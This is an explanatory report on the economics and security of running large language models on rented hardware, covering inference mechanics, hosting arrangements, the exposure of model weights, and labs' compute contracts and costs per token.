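# Running large language models on other companies' hardware: the costs, and the risks to weights and serving methods

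## How a language model is served, and what a lab hands over when it rents the machines

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it is the main component of chatbots and coding assistants. Training produces the model once, over months, while inference, which is answering users' requests with the trained model, continues for as long as anyone uses it. Most of the companies that train the largest models (the labs) own only some of the machines they need for inference and rent the rest from cloud companies and data-centre operators, under contracts that can run to billions of dollars. Some labs also let a cloud company offer the model to its own customers. In this report, the host is whoever operates the machines.

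Renting gives a lab capacity that it could not build in time, and a choice of chips, prices and locations. It also puts the lab's property in another company's building. The most valuable part of that property is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model. Both the cost of renting and the risk to the lab's property depend on what the machine does when a request arrives.

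### One request, from text to answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Suppose a user sends 2,000 tokens, about three pages, and the model answers with 100. The machines that handle the request contain accelerators, chips built for neural-network arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

In the first stage, prefill, the accelerators process all 2,000 input tokens together. In every layer of the model, they compute a "key" and a "value" for each token, which are lists of numbers that the model uses to take account of that token when it processes later ones. The system keeps these lists in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every token of the answer. In the second stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on all those before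 it. Delay is usually measured as time to first token for prefill and time per output token for decode (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Disaggregated Large Language Model Serving for Performance and Energy Implications*).

The two stages strain different parts of the chip. An accelerator can do a certain number of calculations in a second, and it can fetch a certain number of bytes from its memory in a second. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, combine the two limits in a standard formula, the roofline model:

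attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can fetch per second), and I is the number of operations the task performs on each byte. If I is below P/B, the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. In prefill, the chip applies each weight it fetches to many input tokens at once, so I is high and arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode for a single user, the chip must fetch each weight again for every token, so I is low. Kiyawat and Skadron (2026), in *Reimagining LLM Inference Infrastructure with Memory-Centric KV Cache Servers*, put decode at about 0.5 operations per byte. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, needs roughly 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. They report that the GPU spends more than 70% of decode time waiting for memory.

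Batching is the main remedy. The machine runs one decode step for many users together, fetching each weight once and applying it to all of their tokens. *FlashAccel* (2026) notes that all requests share the weights but each has its own KV cache. A bigger batch therefore reduces weight traffic per token but not cache traffic, and the additional caches fill up memory.

The size of a cache follows from the model's design. In the ordinary layout, with 16-bit numbers, it is

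2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes

where the first 2 stands for keys and values, and a key-value head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. For Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 140 gigabytes of weights, Patel and Singh work this out at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Three or four users with very long documents would take up as much memory as the model itself.

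The system can also keep a KV cache after its request ends. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, such as the same long instructions or the earlier part of a conversation, the system can reuse that part of the cache and run prefill only on the rest of the input. The share of input tokens found in the cache is called the cache hit rate.

### An example model with a trillion parameters

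The costs and risks are easier to compare on a single model. The illustrative model used here has one trillion parameters (also called weights). Each is stored in 8 bits, so together they take up one terabyte, spread over 16 accelerators.

The example model is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through every weight. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines a mixture of experts as a model in which each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, in place of one large block. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Only a fraction of the parameters is therefore active for any one token. In the example model, 32 billion are active, about 3% of the total. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of thirty but doesn't reduce the memory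 required, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts, so all of them must stay loaded.

A real model, Kimi K2, closely matches these figures. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released it in 2025 with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 384 experts. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the makers of a widely used open-source serving engine, lists 16 GPUs as the minimum for running the 8-bit version with long inputs. By late 2026, a model of this size is no longer unusually large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends at least 64 accelerators for it. The leading American labs do not publish their models' sizes, although an older article, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, described the weights of Anthropic's Claude as a terabyte-sized file.

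The example model could run on Nvidia's H200, a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which would hold the weights and almost nothing else. Two servers have 2,256 gigabytes. If the serving engine uses 90% of that, which is vLLM's default, about 1,030 gigabytes remain for KV caches after the weights are loaded. Kimi K2 and several other recent models store keys and values in a compressed form. Kiyawat and Skadron's figures for a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, are 61 layers with 512 numbers in each, or about 62 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a request of 32,000 tokens takes up 2 gigabytes, and about 500 such requests fit at once.

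Batching reduces the amount of weight data read per token during decode. Generating one token for a single user requires reading only the 32 gigabytes of active weights. The tokens in a batch of 500 together use nearly every expert, so the machines read the full terabyte at each step, but each step produces 500 tokens, which works out to about 2 gigabytes per token.

| Requests in the batch | Text held for each | Data fetched per step | Data fetched per token of output |
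|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 tokens | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| 500 | 2,000 tokens | about 1,060 GB | about 2 GB |
| 500 | 32,000 tokens | about 2,000 GB | about 4 GB |

Together, the sixteen chips can read 76.8 terabytes per second from memory. A step in the last row therefore takes at least 26 milliseconds, and each user in that batch can receive at most about 38 tokens per second. Traffic between the chips, which is not included in this calculation, slows each step further.

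A mixture of experts also needs larger batches than a dense model does. In a batch of 500 requests, the average expert processes only about 16 tokens, while a dense layer would process all 500. Engineers therefore spread one copy of the model over many more chips and pool the requests. *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (Mooncake team, LMSYS, 2025) describes such a system on 128 H200s. It used 32 chips for prefill and 96 for decode, with a decode batch of 480, and reached 224,000 input tokens and 288,000 output tokens per second. Each chip handled 7,000 tokens per second in prefill but 3,000 in decode, so an output token took more than twice the machine time of an input token.

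These are the capacities of each stage alone. With the benchmark's requests of 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the prefill chips could supply only 112 requests per second. Those requests need 11,200 output tokens per second, a small fraction of what the decode chips could deliver. The right split of chips between the two stages depends on what users send, so a lab that knows its traffic well can run the same hardware far more cheaply than one that does not.

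### Five arrangements

The serving stack is the software that runs a model's weights on hardware to produce answers. It consists of the engine, the code for each type of chip, the scheduler that groups requests into batches, the cache, and the router that assigns each request to a machine. Arrangements for using other companies' hardware differ mainly in who runs this stack.

A lab can run its own software on rented machines. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the lab receives a virtual machine (a software-made computer inside a real one), or sometimes the bare server, and controls everything that runs there. The cloud company keeps the servers, the links between the chips and the network. The lab's methods stay private as long as nobody inspects the machine through the hardware or software beneath it.

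In a managed model service the lab gives up much more. Amazon's version is Bedrock, which lets customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use models from many labs. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the lab delivers its model, and Bedrock then makes "a deep copy" of the lab's inference and training software in accounts that Amazon's staff own and operate. The lab can't access those accounts, so it can't see the logs or what customers write. However, certain models are now available only to customers who let Bedrock pass their data to the lab, according to AWS's *Data retention* page, although the lab's software is still in Amazon's accounts.

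Neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators, divide control with the lab in the same way as a large cloud. Moving a model to one can take little work. A guide by Hyperstack, a neocloud, describes how its staff loaded Kimi K3, with 1,561 gigabytes of weights, onto 32 H100s in July 2026 and had a working service eleven minutes after the software started. On an inference marketplace, by contrast, the operators run the stack themselves and sell answers by the token, so they need weights they can run. A lab that has already published its weights loses nothing by this, but a lab with a secret model would have to hand its weights to many small hosts at once, on the same terms as to a managed service.

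Some customers will not send their data out, so the model has to go to them. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two forms in which Google offers its Gemini models for customers' own buildings. One is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies, while the other is connected and runs on the customer's hardware with software that Google manages. The customer then hosts the model and could try to look at the weights. For the connected form, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes protecting weights and prompts with an enclave, a part of a machine that hardware seals off from the machine's operator.

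The last arrangement puts the machines in people's homes, and has two quite different versions. In one, SPAN, an American maker of electrical panels, owns and runs the boxes and pays the household for space and power. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* reports 16 GPUs and a power draw of 12.5 kilowatts per home, with a trial in 100 homes planned for autumn 2026. The GPUs that SPAN (2026) names for the launch have 96 gigabytes of memory each, so one home's box could in principle hold the whole example model, although the links between such GPUs are much slower than those in a data-centre server. Rao and Lander (2026), in *XFRA White Paper*, promise secure enclosures, tamper-evident seals and the ability to revoke a stolen machine's credentials. Revocation stops the machine from fetching anything new, but data already on its disks is protected only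 if it is encrypted.

In the other version, people lend their own computers. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market of this kind and acknowledge that the owner of an ordinary machine can read the prompts it receives. Their market would start with models that fit on a single consumer GPU. Systems that split a model among volunteers' machines can run somewhat larger ones. *Parallax* (2025) tested models of up to tens of billions of parameters, still far smaller than the example model. Lin and Zhang's safeguard is to audit workers by repeating randomly chosen jobs, about 0.3 per worker per day in their example. Workers who fail can lose their unpaid earnings. This deters owners from running a cheaper model than the one ordered, but it would do nothing to stop them from copying the weights.

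The table shows who controls what. Every arrangement has plaintext (unencrypted) weights somewhere. Jain and colleagues point out that GPUs hold weights in memory as plaintext even in Nvidia's protected mode, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Hosts seldom publish who holds the encryption keys, so the column on keys is mostly inferred from who runs the software that unlocks the weights.

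| Arrangement | Building | Operating system | Serving stack | Keys | Who can reach plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's software on a large cloud | Host | Lab, with the host's software beneath it | Lab | Lab, perhaps through the host's key service | Lab; host, through the hardware |
| Managed model service | Host | Host | Host, with a copy of the lab's software | Host | Host |
| Neocloud rental | Host | Lab, on a bare server; otherwise as on a large cloud | Lab | Lab | Lab; host, through the hardware |
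| Inference marketplace | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Customer's premises | Customer | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab; customer, if the enclave fails |
| Home, company's box | Household | Company | Company or its client | Company or its client | Whoever runs the stack; anyone who defeats the box's protections |
| Home, owner's computer | Household | Household | Household, with the network's software | Household | Household |

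### What is at stake

RAND, an American research institute, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because a lab's spending on data, research staff and computing goes into producing one file, and a thief who has that file can skip all of the spending. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that theft also endangers the public, since many of a model's safeguards are in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, and someone with their own copy could tamper with those safeguards.

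The second asset is serving know-how, which means the lab's unpublished methods for running a model cheaply and fast, including the details of the model's design that these reveal. The Mooncake team, for example, had to choose how many chips to give each stage, and kept 96 spare copies of experts on the decode machines so that popular experts would not hold up the rest. The team published these details, but a lab that competes on price would rather keep them secret. A later RAND report on the broader body of techniques behind AI progress finds that such knowledge is much harder to contain than weights, because it is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

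The two assets are worth more together. Weights are hard to use without the model's architecture, which is why Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the architecture among the things to protect, though it names the trained weights as the most likely target. Someone with the weights and architecture could still run the model on open-source software without the lab's stack, but it would cost more. A managed service puts the weights, the architecture and the stack in the same accounts.

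Users' data, the third asset, matters here only where it affects the other two, which it does mainly through distillation. In distillation, which Brundage describes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an attacker trains a similar model on the original's outputs, without access to the weights. A host that can read the answers passing through its machines can collect those outputs without posing as a customer.

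All of this applies to training too, since labs also train on rented machines. Jain and colleagues argue that inference exposes the weights differently. During training, the weights change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters. Afterwards, the finished weights go out to many sites, load into the accelerators' memory when the service starts, and stay there unchanged through millions of requests. An attacker who can read only a small part of them at a time can therefore return for more and combine the pieces. The contrast is less sharp than Jain and colleagues suggest, because training runs save their progress to disk at intervals. A copy from the last week of training is nearly the finished model, though there are few such copies and the lab knows where they are.

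A lab needs more copies of a model's weights as demand for inference grows. If it ran the example model on 16,000 rented accelerators, 16 to a copy, it would keep 1,000 complete sets of weights in memory, perhaps in a dozen buildings under several hosts. Each chip would hold about 62 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the model, but the other fifteen parts would be in the same server and the one next to it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes defending against the most capable attackers, foreign states, with a purpose-built facility that has strict internal partitions and one-way data links. RAND recommends such a facility for national security and emergency response. Ordinary rented capacity has none of these protections unless the lab asks for them and pays.

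## Who rents machines to the labs, and on what terms

The best public record of what a lab rents comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American law required it to disclose its large obligations before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company filed amendments on 2 and 10 November. The first amendment listed about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for computing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, with half due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch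 to 2045* (2026).

Six hosts account for a little over half of the 2 November total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for the three large clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the sum for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI lab xAI. The figures for Nscale and Lambda, both neoclouds, come from a November note by Nick Patience, a technology analyst, and from ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026).

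| Host | Commitment | Share of $895.4bn | Period | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | 13.5% | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | 13.5% | May 2026 to 2029 | either side, on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | 12.3% | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
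| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | 5.0% | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or block by block for capacity it has not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | 5.0% | six years | depends on Nscale finding the money |
| Lambda | $41.3bn | 4.6% | signed in 2026 | either side may now end $34.9bn of it |

Another large part is for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partner companies find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

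Labs use only some of this computing to serve customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and reports an estimate that less than a third of it went to serving customers. Consistent with that estimate, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving tokens at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill. Kahn's figure for research computing and infrastructure, $9.7 billion, is larger than Downing's entire bill, so it probably includes other research costs. Most accelerators can be used for either research or serving, so a lab that runs short of serving capacity can take machines from research and return them at night, when fewer people are asking questions.

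### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI depended even more heavily on one host. In 2025, about 81% of its cost of revenue (the direct cost of delivering its products) went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. That figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which summarises OpenAI's audited accounts, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron. OpenAI has since spread its demand over more hosts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, companies announced or newspapers reported contracts with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion), Amazon ($38 billion), CoreWeave (up to $22.4 billion) and the chip company Cerebras (more than $10 billion). These are headline values at signing, and they are a poor guide to what OpenAI must pay if it needs less capacity. In May 2026, IDC (2026) still judged that Anthropic had less committed capacity than OpenAI.

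Google is the main exception among the leading labs because it serves its Gemini models mostly on its own TPUs in its own data centres. Its weights therefore rarely need to enter another company's building. But Google does consider renting. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Nscale's capacity went to Anthropic only after Microsoft and Google had both considered and declined it. Microsoft rents GPUs from other companies, and Sean reports that some of them are arriving late. A lab that signs with a large cloud may therefore have its model running on machines that the cloud rents from someone else.

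### Why labs don't simply build

Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia shows roughly what building would cost. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* puts the whole 1.35-gigawatt project at $71 billion, two thirds of it for processors. That is about $53 billion per gigawatt, close to the upper estimate of $50 billion that The Information attributes to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reports that Anthropic is renting about 460 megawatts there for $45 billion over six years. A proportional share of the construction cost would be $24 billion.

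Anthropic will pay nearly twice what its part of the campus costs to build, although the rent presumably also covers electricity, staff, interest and Nscale's profit. In exchange, Anthropic doesn't need $24 billion at the start, and Nscale will own the building and its old chips after six years.

When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, too little for it to fund such a programme itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside financing made up the shortfall. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest block of this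 supported debt pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%. The rates differ partly because the supported lenders are also repaid first.

The scarcest input is a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment on order, so money alone wouldn't have produced the machines in time. Epoch AI lists five sites, totaling 1.43 gigawatts, that the neocloud Fluidstack is leasing from several developers for Anthropic. Using several developers let construction start in many places at once. It also means many companies are involved in each building. At Lake Mariner, in New York State, TeraWulf develops the buildings, Fluidstack rents and runs them, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack fails to pay.

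A lab that wants several kinds of chip also needs several suppliers, because not every company offers every kind. Google said in the spring of 2026 that it would sell TPUs for use in customers' own data centres, but the neoclouds Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave did not want to offer them, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse* (2026).

Labs also rent because they can't be sure how much capacity they will need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. A company that plans this way will usually have too little capacity. In 2026, demand for Anthropic's coding and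 office tools surprised the company, and The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the scramble for capacity that followed.

A lab that runs short of computing capacity has few options beyond limiting usage, temporarily turning away new customers or buying scarcer capacity elsewhere, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic seems to have done at least two of these. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, against 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. The amended filing says that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under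 multi-year contracts, and lists it as a main reason for that quarter's $567 million operating loss.

### What the terms make a lab do

Google's and Amazon's contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must spend a minimum or pay the difference. Sean calculates that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn notes that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, which is why the company now offers discounts to those who commit to a fixed minimum for several years.

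Suppose a lab has committed to enough machines for 1,000 copies of the example model, spread over several hosts, but its users need only 700. The total rent stays the same, so rent per token is 43% higher than if every machine were busy. Moving requests away from an inconvenient site would save nothing. The lab does better to fill that site with whatever work it can before renting more machines, even if the site's chips are its second choice or the users are far away.

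Late delivery has a similar effect. If a host that should have supplied 250 of the 1,000 copies opens six months late, the lab must serve all its requests on the machines already running. The lab usually owes nothing for capacity it has not received, but it must replace that capacity in the expensive short-term market. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel blocks that Microsoft fails to deliver, which limits what Anthropic pays but doesn't replace the missing accelerators.

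The $34.9 billion part of Lambda's contract with Anthropic is for a data centre in Nueces County, Texas, which the former bitcoin-mining company Hut 8 is developing, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Lambda missed its deadline to secure the site's lease. ServerNews reports that either side may now end the contract and that neither has given notice. Sina Finance's *Anthropic 新增约 100 亿美元微软、谷歌云算力采* (2026) adds that Anthropic has "no present intention" of ending it. With demand this high, a late data centre is probably worth more to Anthropic than a cancelled contract. In the same month, Anthropic committed about $10 billion more to Microsoft and Google.

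SpaceX, by contrast, rents machines to Anthropic under two agreements that can be ended on 90 days' notice. The first is for $1.25 billion a month, and the two together reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Either side can give notice from January 2027 on the first agreement and from March on the second. After that, Anthropic is committed to only about three months' rent at any time, or roughly $9 billion, although the headline value is $120.5 billion. If SpaceX gives notice as early as it can, Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May 2027.

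The example model's terabyte of weights would cross a link of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes, but finding free accelerators for thousands of copies, and software that runs well on them, could take much longer than 90 days. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, rebuilt systems and slower service. It made that estimate in the second quarter, before the later agreements, so the cost is probably higher now. To be ready for such a notice, a lab has to keep its model working at other hosts beforehand, which puts more copies of the weights in more buildings.

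SpaceX has reason not to give notice, because it earned $5.028 billion in the third quarter, more than a third of its revenue, from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is close to the $5.0 billion Anthropic reported for short-term computing in the same quarter, though neither company's filing connects the two figures. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that comes online, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX first.

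### One host or many

Patience thinks that having several suppliers protects Anthropic if a smaller one runs into trouble, provided Anthropic can move its work quickly. To do this, Anthropic has built software that assigns each task to a chip and a cloud. The software covers Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that the company credits it with lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier. Being able to move work also lets a lab refuse a supplier's price. But it takes engineering work, because each type of chip needs its own code, and it helps less when every host is full.

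The largest hosts also compete with the labs that rent from them. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could "gain insight" into its business that would help them compete with it. Even without looking at the weights, a host can see how many machines a lab uses, when they are busy and how fast demand is growing. All three companies have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, which gives them a reason to want it to do well but makes it harder for it to leave. Spreading the work across the three doesn't remove the problem, because each competes with Anthropic, as does SpaceX through xAI.

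The smaller hosts mostly have no competing models, but many of them have little money. TechFeed reports that Nscale's revenue in 2025 was about $33 million, while its signed contracts come to about $103 billion. Its contract with Anthropic obliges it only to make its "best efforts" to find financing, which it had not yet secured in mid-November. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, a sign that lenders see a real chance of not being repaid. It also reports that Nvidia now promises support only to neoclouds that already have their own financing and running capacity. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24%, can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits. Nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027, and Anthropic could lose SpaceX as a host months before then.

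These facts qualify Epoch AI's August conclusion that financing was unlikely to hold back the largest labs. Google or Broadcom backed the deals it studied. Hosts without such a backer are finding it much harder to borrow, and those hosts would have let Anthropic depend less on its rivals.

Through Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is trying to avoid both problems by securing buildings early and ordering chips only once it knows what it needs. In Kentucky, for example, it has leased about 401 megawatts of capacity from TeraWulf for twenty years, long enough to replace the chips several times. The plan would give Anthropic more control over the hardware and make it less dependent on competitors, but the weights would still sit in buildings that other companies manage.

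## What a token costs on rented hardware, including energy

A lab rents machines by the hour and sells tokens, so its cost per token depends on how much it gets out of each hour:

cost per token = hourly rent ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a machine's possible output that it delivers over time. Suppose the 16 accelerators that run the example model rent for $3 an hour each and together produce 20,000 tokens a second at full load. They cost $48 an hour and can produce 72 million tokens in that time, which works out to $0.67 per million tokens. If users' requests fill only half of that capacity, the cost doubles to $1.33 per million.

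Both assumptions are fairly close to 2026 conditions. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October Nvidia's H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The H200s in the example have more memory than the H100, so $3 may be a little low. Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rents for late November of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300. The example's hardware can produce at most about 19,000 tokens a second for 500 users with 32,000 tokens of text each.

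Published costs per token are hard to compare because some are averaged over output tokens only and others over input and output tokens together. On the Mooncake team's 128-chip system, an H200 handled 7,000 tokens a second in prefill or 3,000 in decode. At $3 an hour, that is $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost about an eighth of a cent. That works out to $1.23 per million tokens if only output is counted and $0.14 if all 9,000 tokens are.

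Hosts and labs rarely publish their utilisation, but traffic records give some idea of it. Wang, Rattihalli and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs (Extended)*, cite records from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the peak load was 1.7 times the average for conversation and 2.8 times for coding. A lab that rented just enough machines for the peak, and used them for nothing else, would have a utilisation of 59% for conversation, which would raise the example's $0.67 to $1.13, and 36% for coding, which would raise it to $1.87.

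### DeepSeek's fleet in 2025

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the servers running its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours in late February 2025. The two models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them supplied by a cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, the day cost $87,072, according to The Decoder.

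Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each server handled about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill, including those from the cache, or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. At $16 an hour per server, that comes to $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those throughputs, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which together match the average fleet size. The throughputs must therefore be averages over the servers in use, so they already include most of the quiet periods.

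DeepSeek's inference costs exclude the servers it moved to research and training at night. If it had kept all 278 servers it used at its peak on inference all day, the bill would have been about $107,000, or 23% more for the same tokens. A lab with research to run can avoid that extra cost, but a company that only serves models has to find another customer for the idle servers at night or pay for them itself.

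DeepSeek also calculated that charging R1's prices for every token would have brought in revenue of $562,027, for a profit of 545% on the cost of the machines. Its actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, because the company charged for only some of its services. The costs include only GPU rent, so the 545% is a poor measure of DeepSeek's profits as a company. The calculation does show that serving a large model could cost far less than the list price in early 2025, at least for users willing to accept 20 to 22 tokens a second.

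### Why large installations are cheaper per token

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how batching affects Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters like the example model, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200s. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read them from memory in 0.868 milliseconds. Producing 1,000 tokens for each user takes 1,000 reads, or 868 milliseconds, however many users share them. Each user's share of that time is 87 milliseconds with 10 users and 1 millisecond with 870.

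With 8,000 input tokens per request, reading the KV caches adds about half a millisecond per user. Past about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users slows everyone without raising total output. With 25,000 input tokens, this happens at about 130 users, because arithmetic grows faster than memory traffic as the text gets longer.

On the H200s in this example, memory usually runs out first. One copy of the model takes up a terabyte whether the lab spreads it over 8 chips or 128, and the KV caches must fit in the memory that remains.

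| Chips per copy | Memory left for caches | Requests of 32,000 tokens at once | Highest possible output per second | Cost per million output tokens at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 GB | 7 | about 1,100 tokens | about $6 |
| 16 | 1,030 GB | 515 | 19,500 tokens | $0.68 |
| 32 | 3,060 GB | 1,530 | 58,000 tokens | $0.46 |
| 64 | 7,120 GB | 3,560 | 135,000 tokens | $0.40 |
| 128 | 15,240 GB | 7,620 | 288,000 tokens | $0.37 |

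The table covers decode only and assumes that the chips read their memory at full speed. It also ignores traffic between chips, which grows as the lab adds more of them. In the table, going from 16 chips to 32 cuts the cost by a third, while going from 64 to 128 saves only 7%. The minimum efficient size, beyond which extra chips save little, is therefore around 32 to 64 chips for this model. A dense model with 32 billion parameters does about as much arithmetic per token, but it would fit on a single H200 with memory left over because it has no idle experts to store.

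A large installation also needs enough traffic to keep it busy. Sixty-four chips bring the cost down to $0.40 per million tokens only when they are serving about 3,560 requests at once. If users ask for only 19,500 tokens a second, which 16 chips could supply, the lab pays for four times as many chips as it needs, and each million tokens costs about $2.70.

Real systems fall well short of their full memory bandwidth. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth. At 30%, the table's costs would be more than three times as high. Speculative decoding makes up for much of this loss. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, which takes little longer than producing a single token. Epoch AI estimates that this triples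 decode output at a given batch size, and raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once prefill is included.

### Speed for each user against total output

With a smaller batch, the chips read fewer KV caches at each step, so steps are shorter and every user receives tokens faster. But each step also produces fewer tokens while the rent stays the same, so each token costs more. The best public measurements of this tradeoff come from InferenceX, a benchmark run by the chip-industry research company SemiAnalysis.

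SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* covers models of the same size as the example. On GB200 racks, a million tokens cost $0.058 when each user receives 64 tokens a second, $0.334 at 103 and $0.705 at 141. Over that range, simultaneous requests fall from about 1,200 to 27. Serving a user 2.2 times as fast therefore costs 12 times as much per token. The page describes the costs as per output token in one place and per total token in another, so this ratio is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

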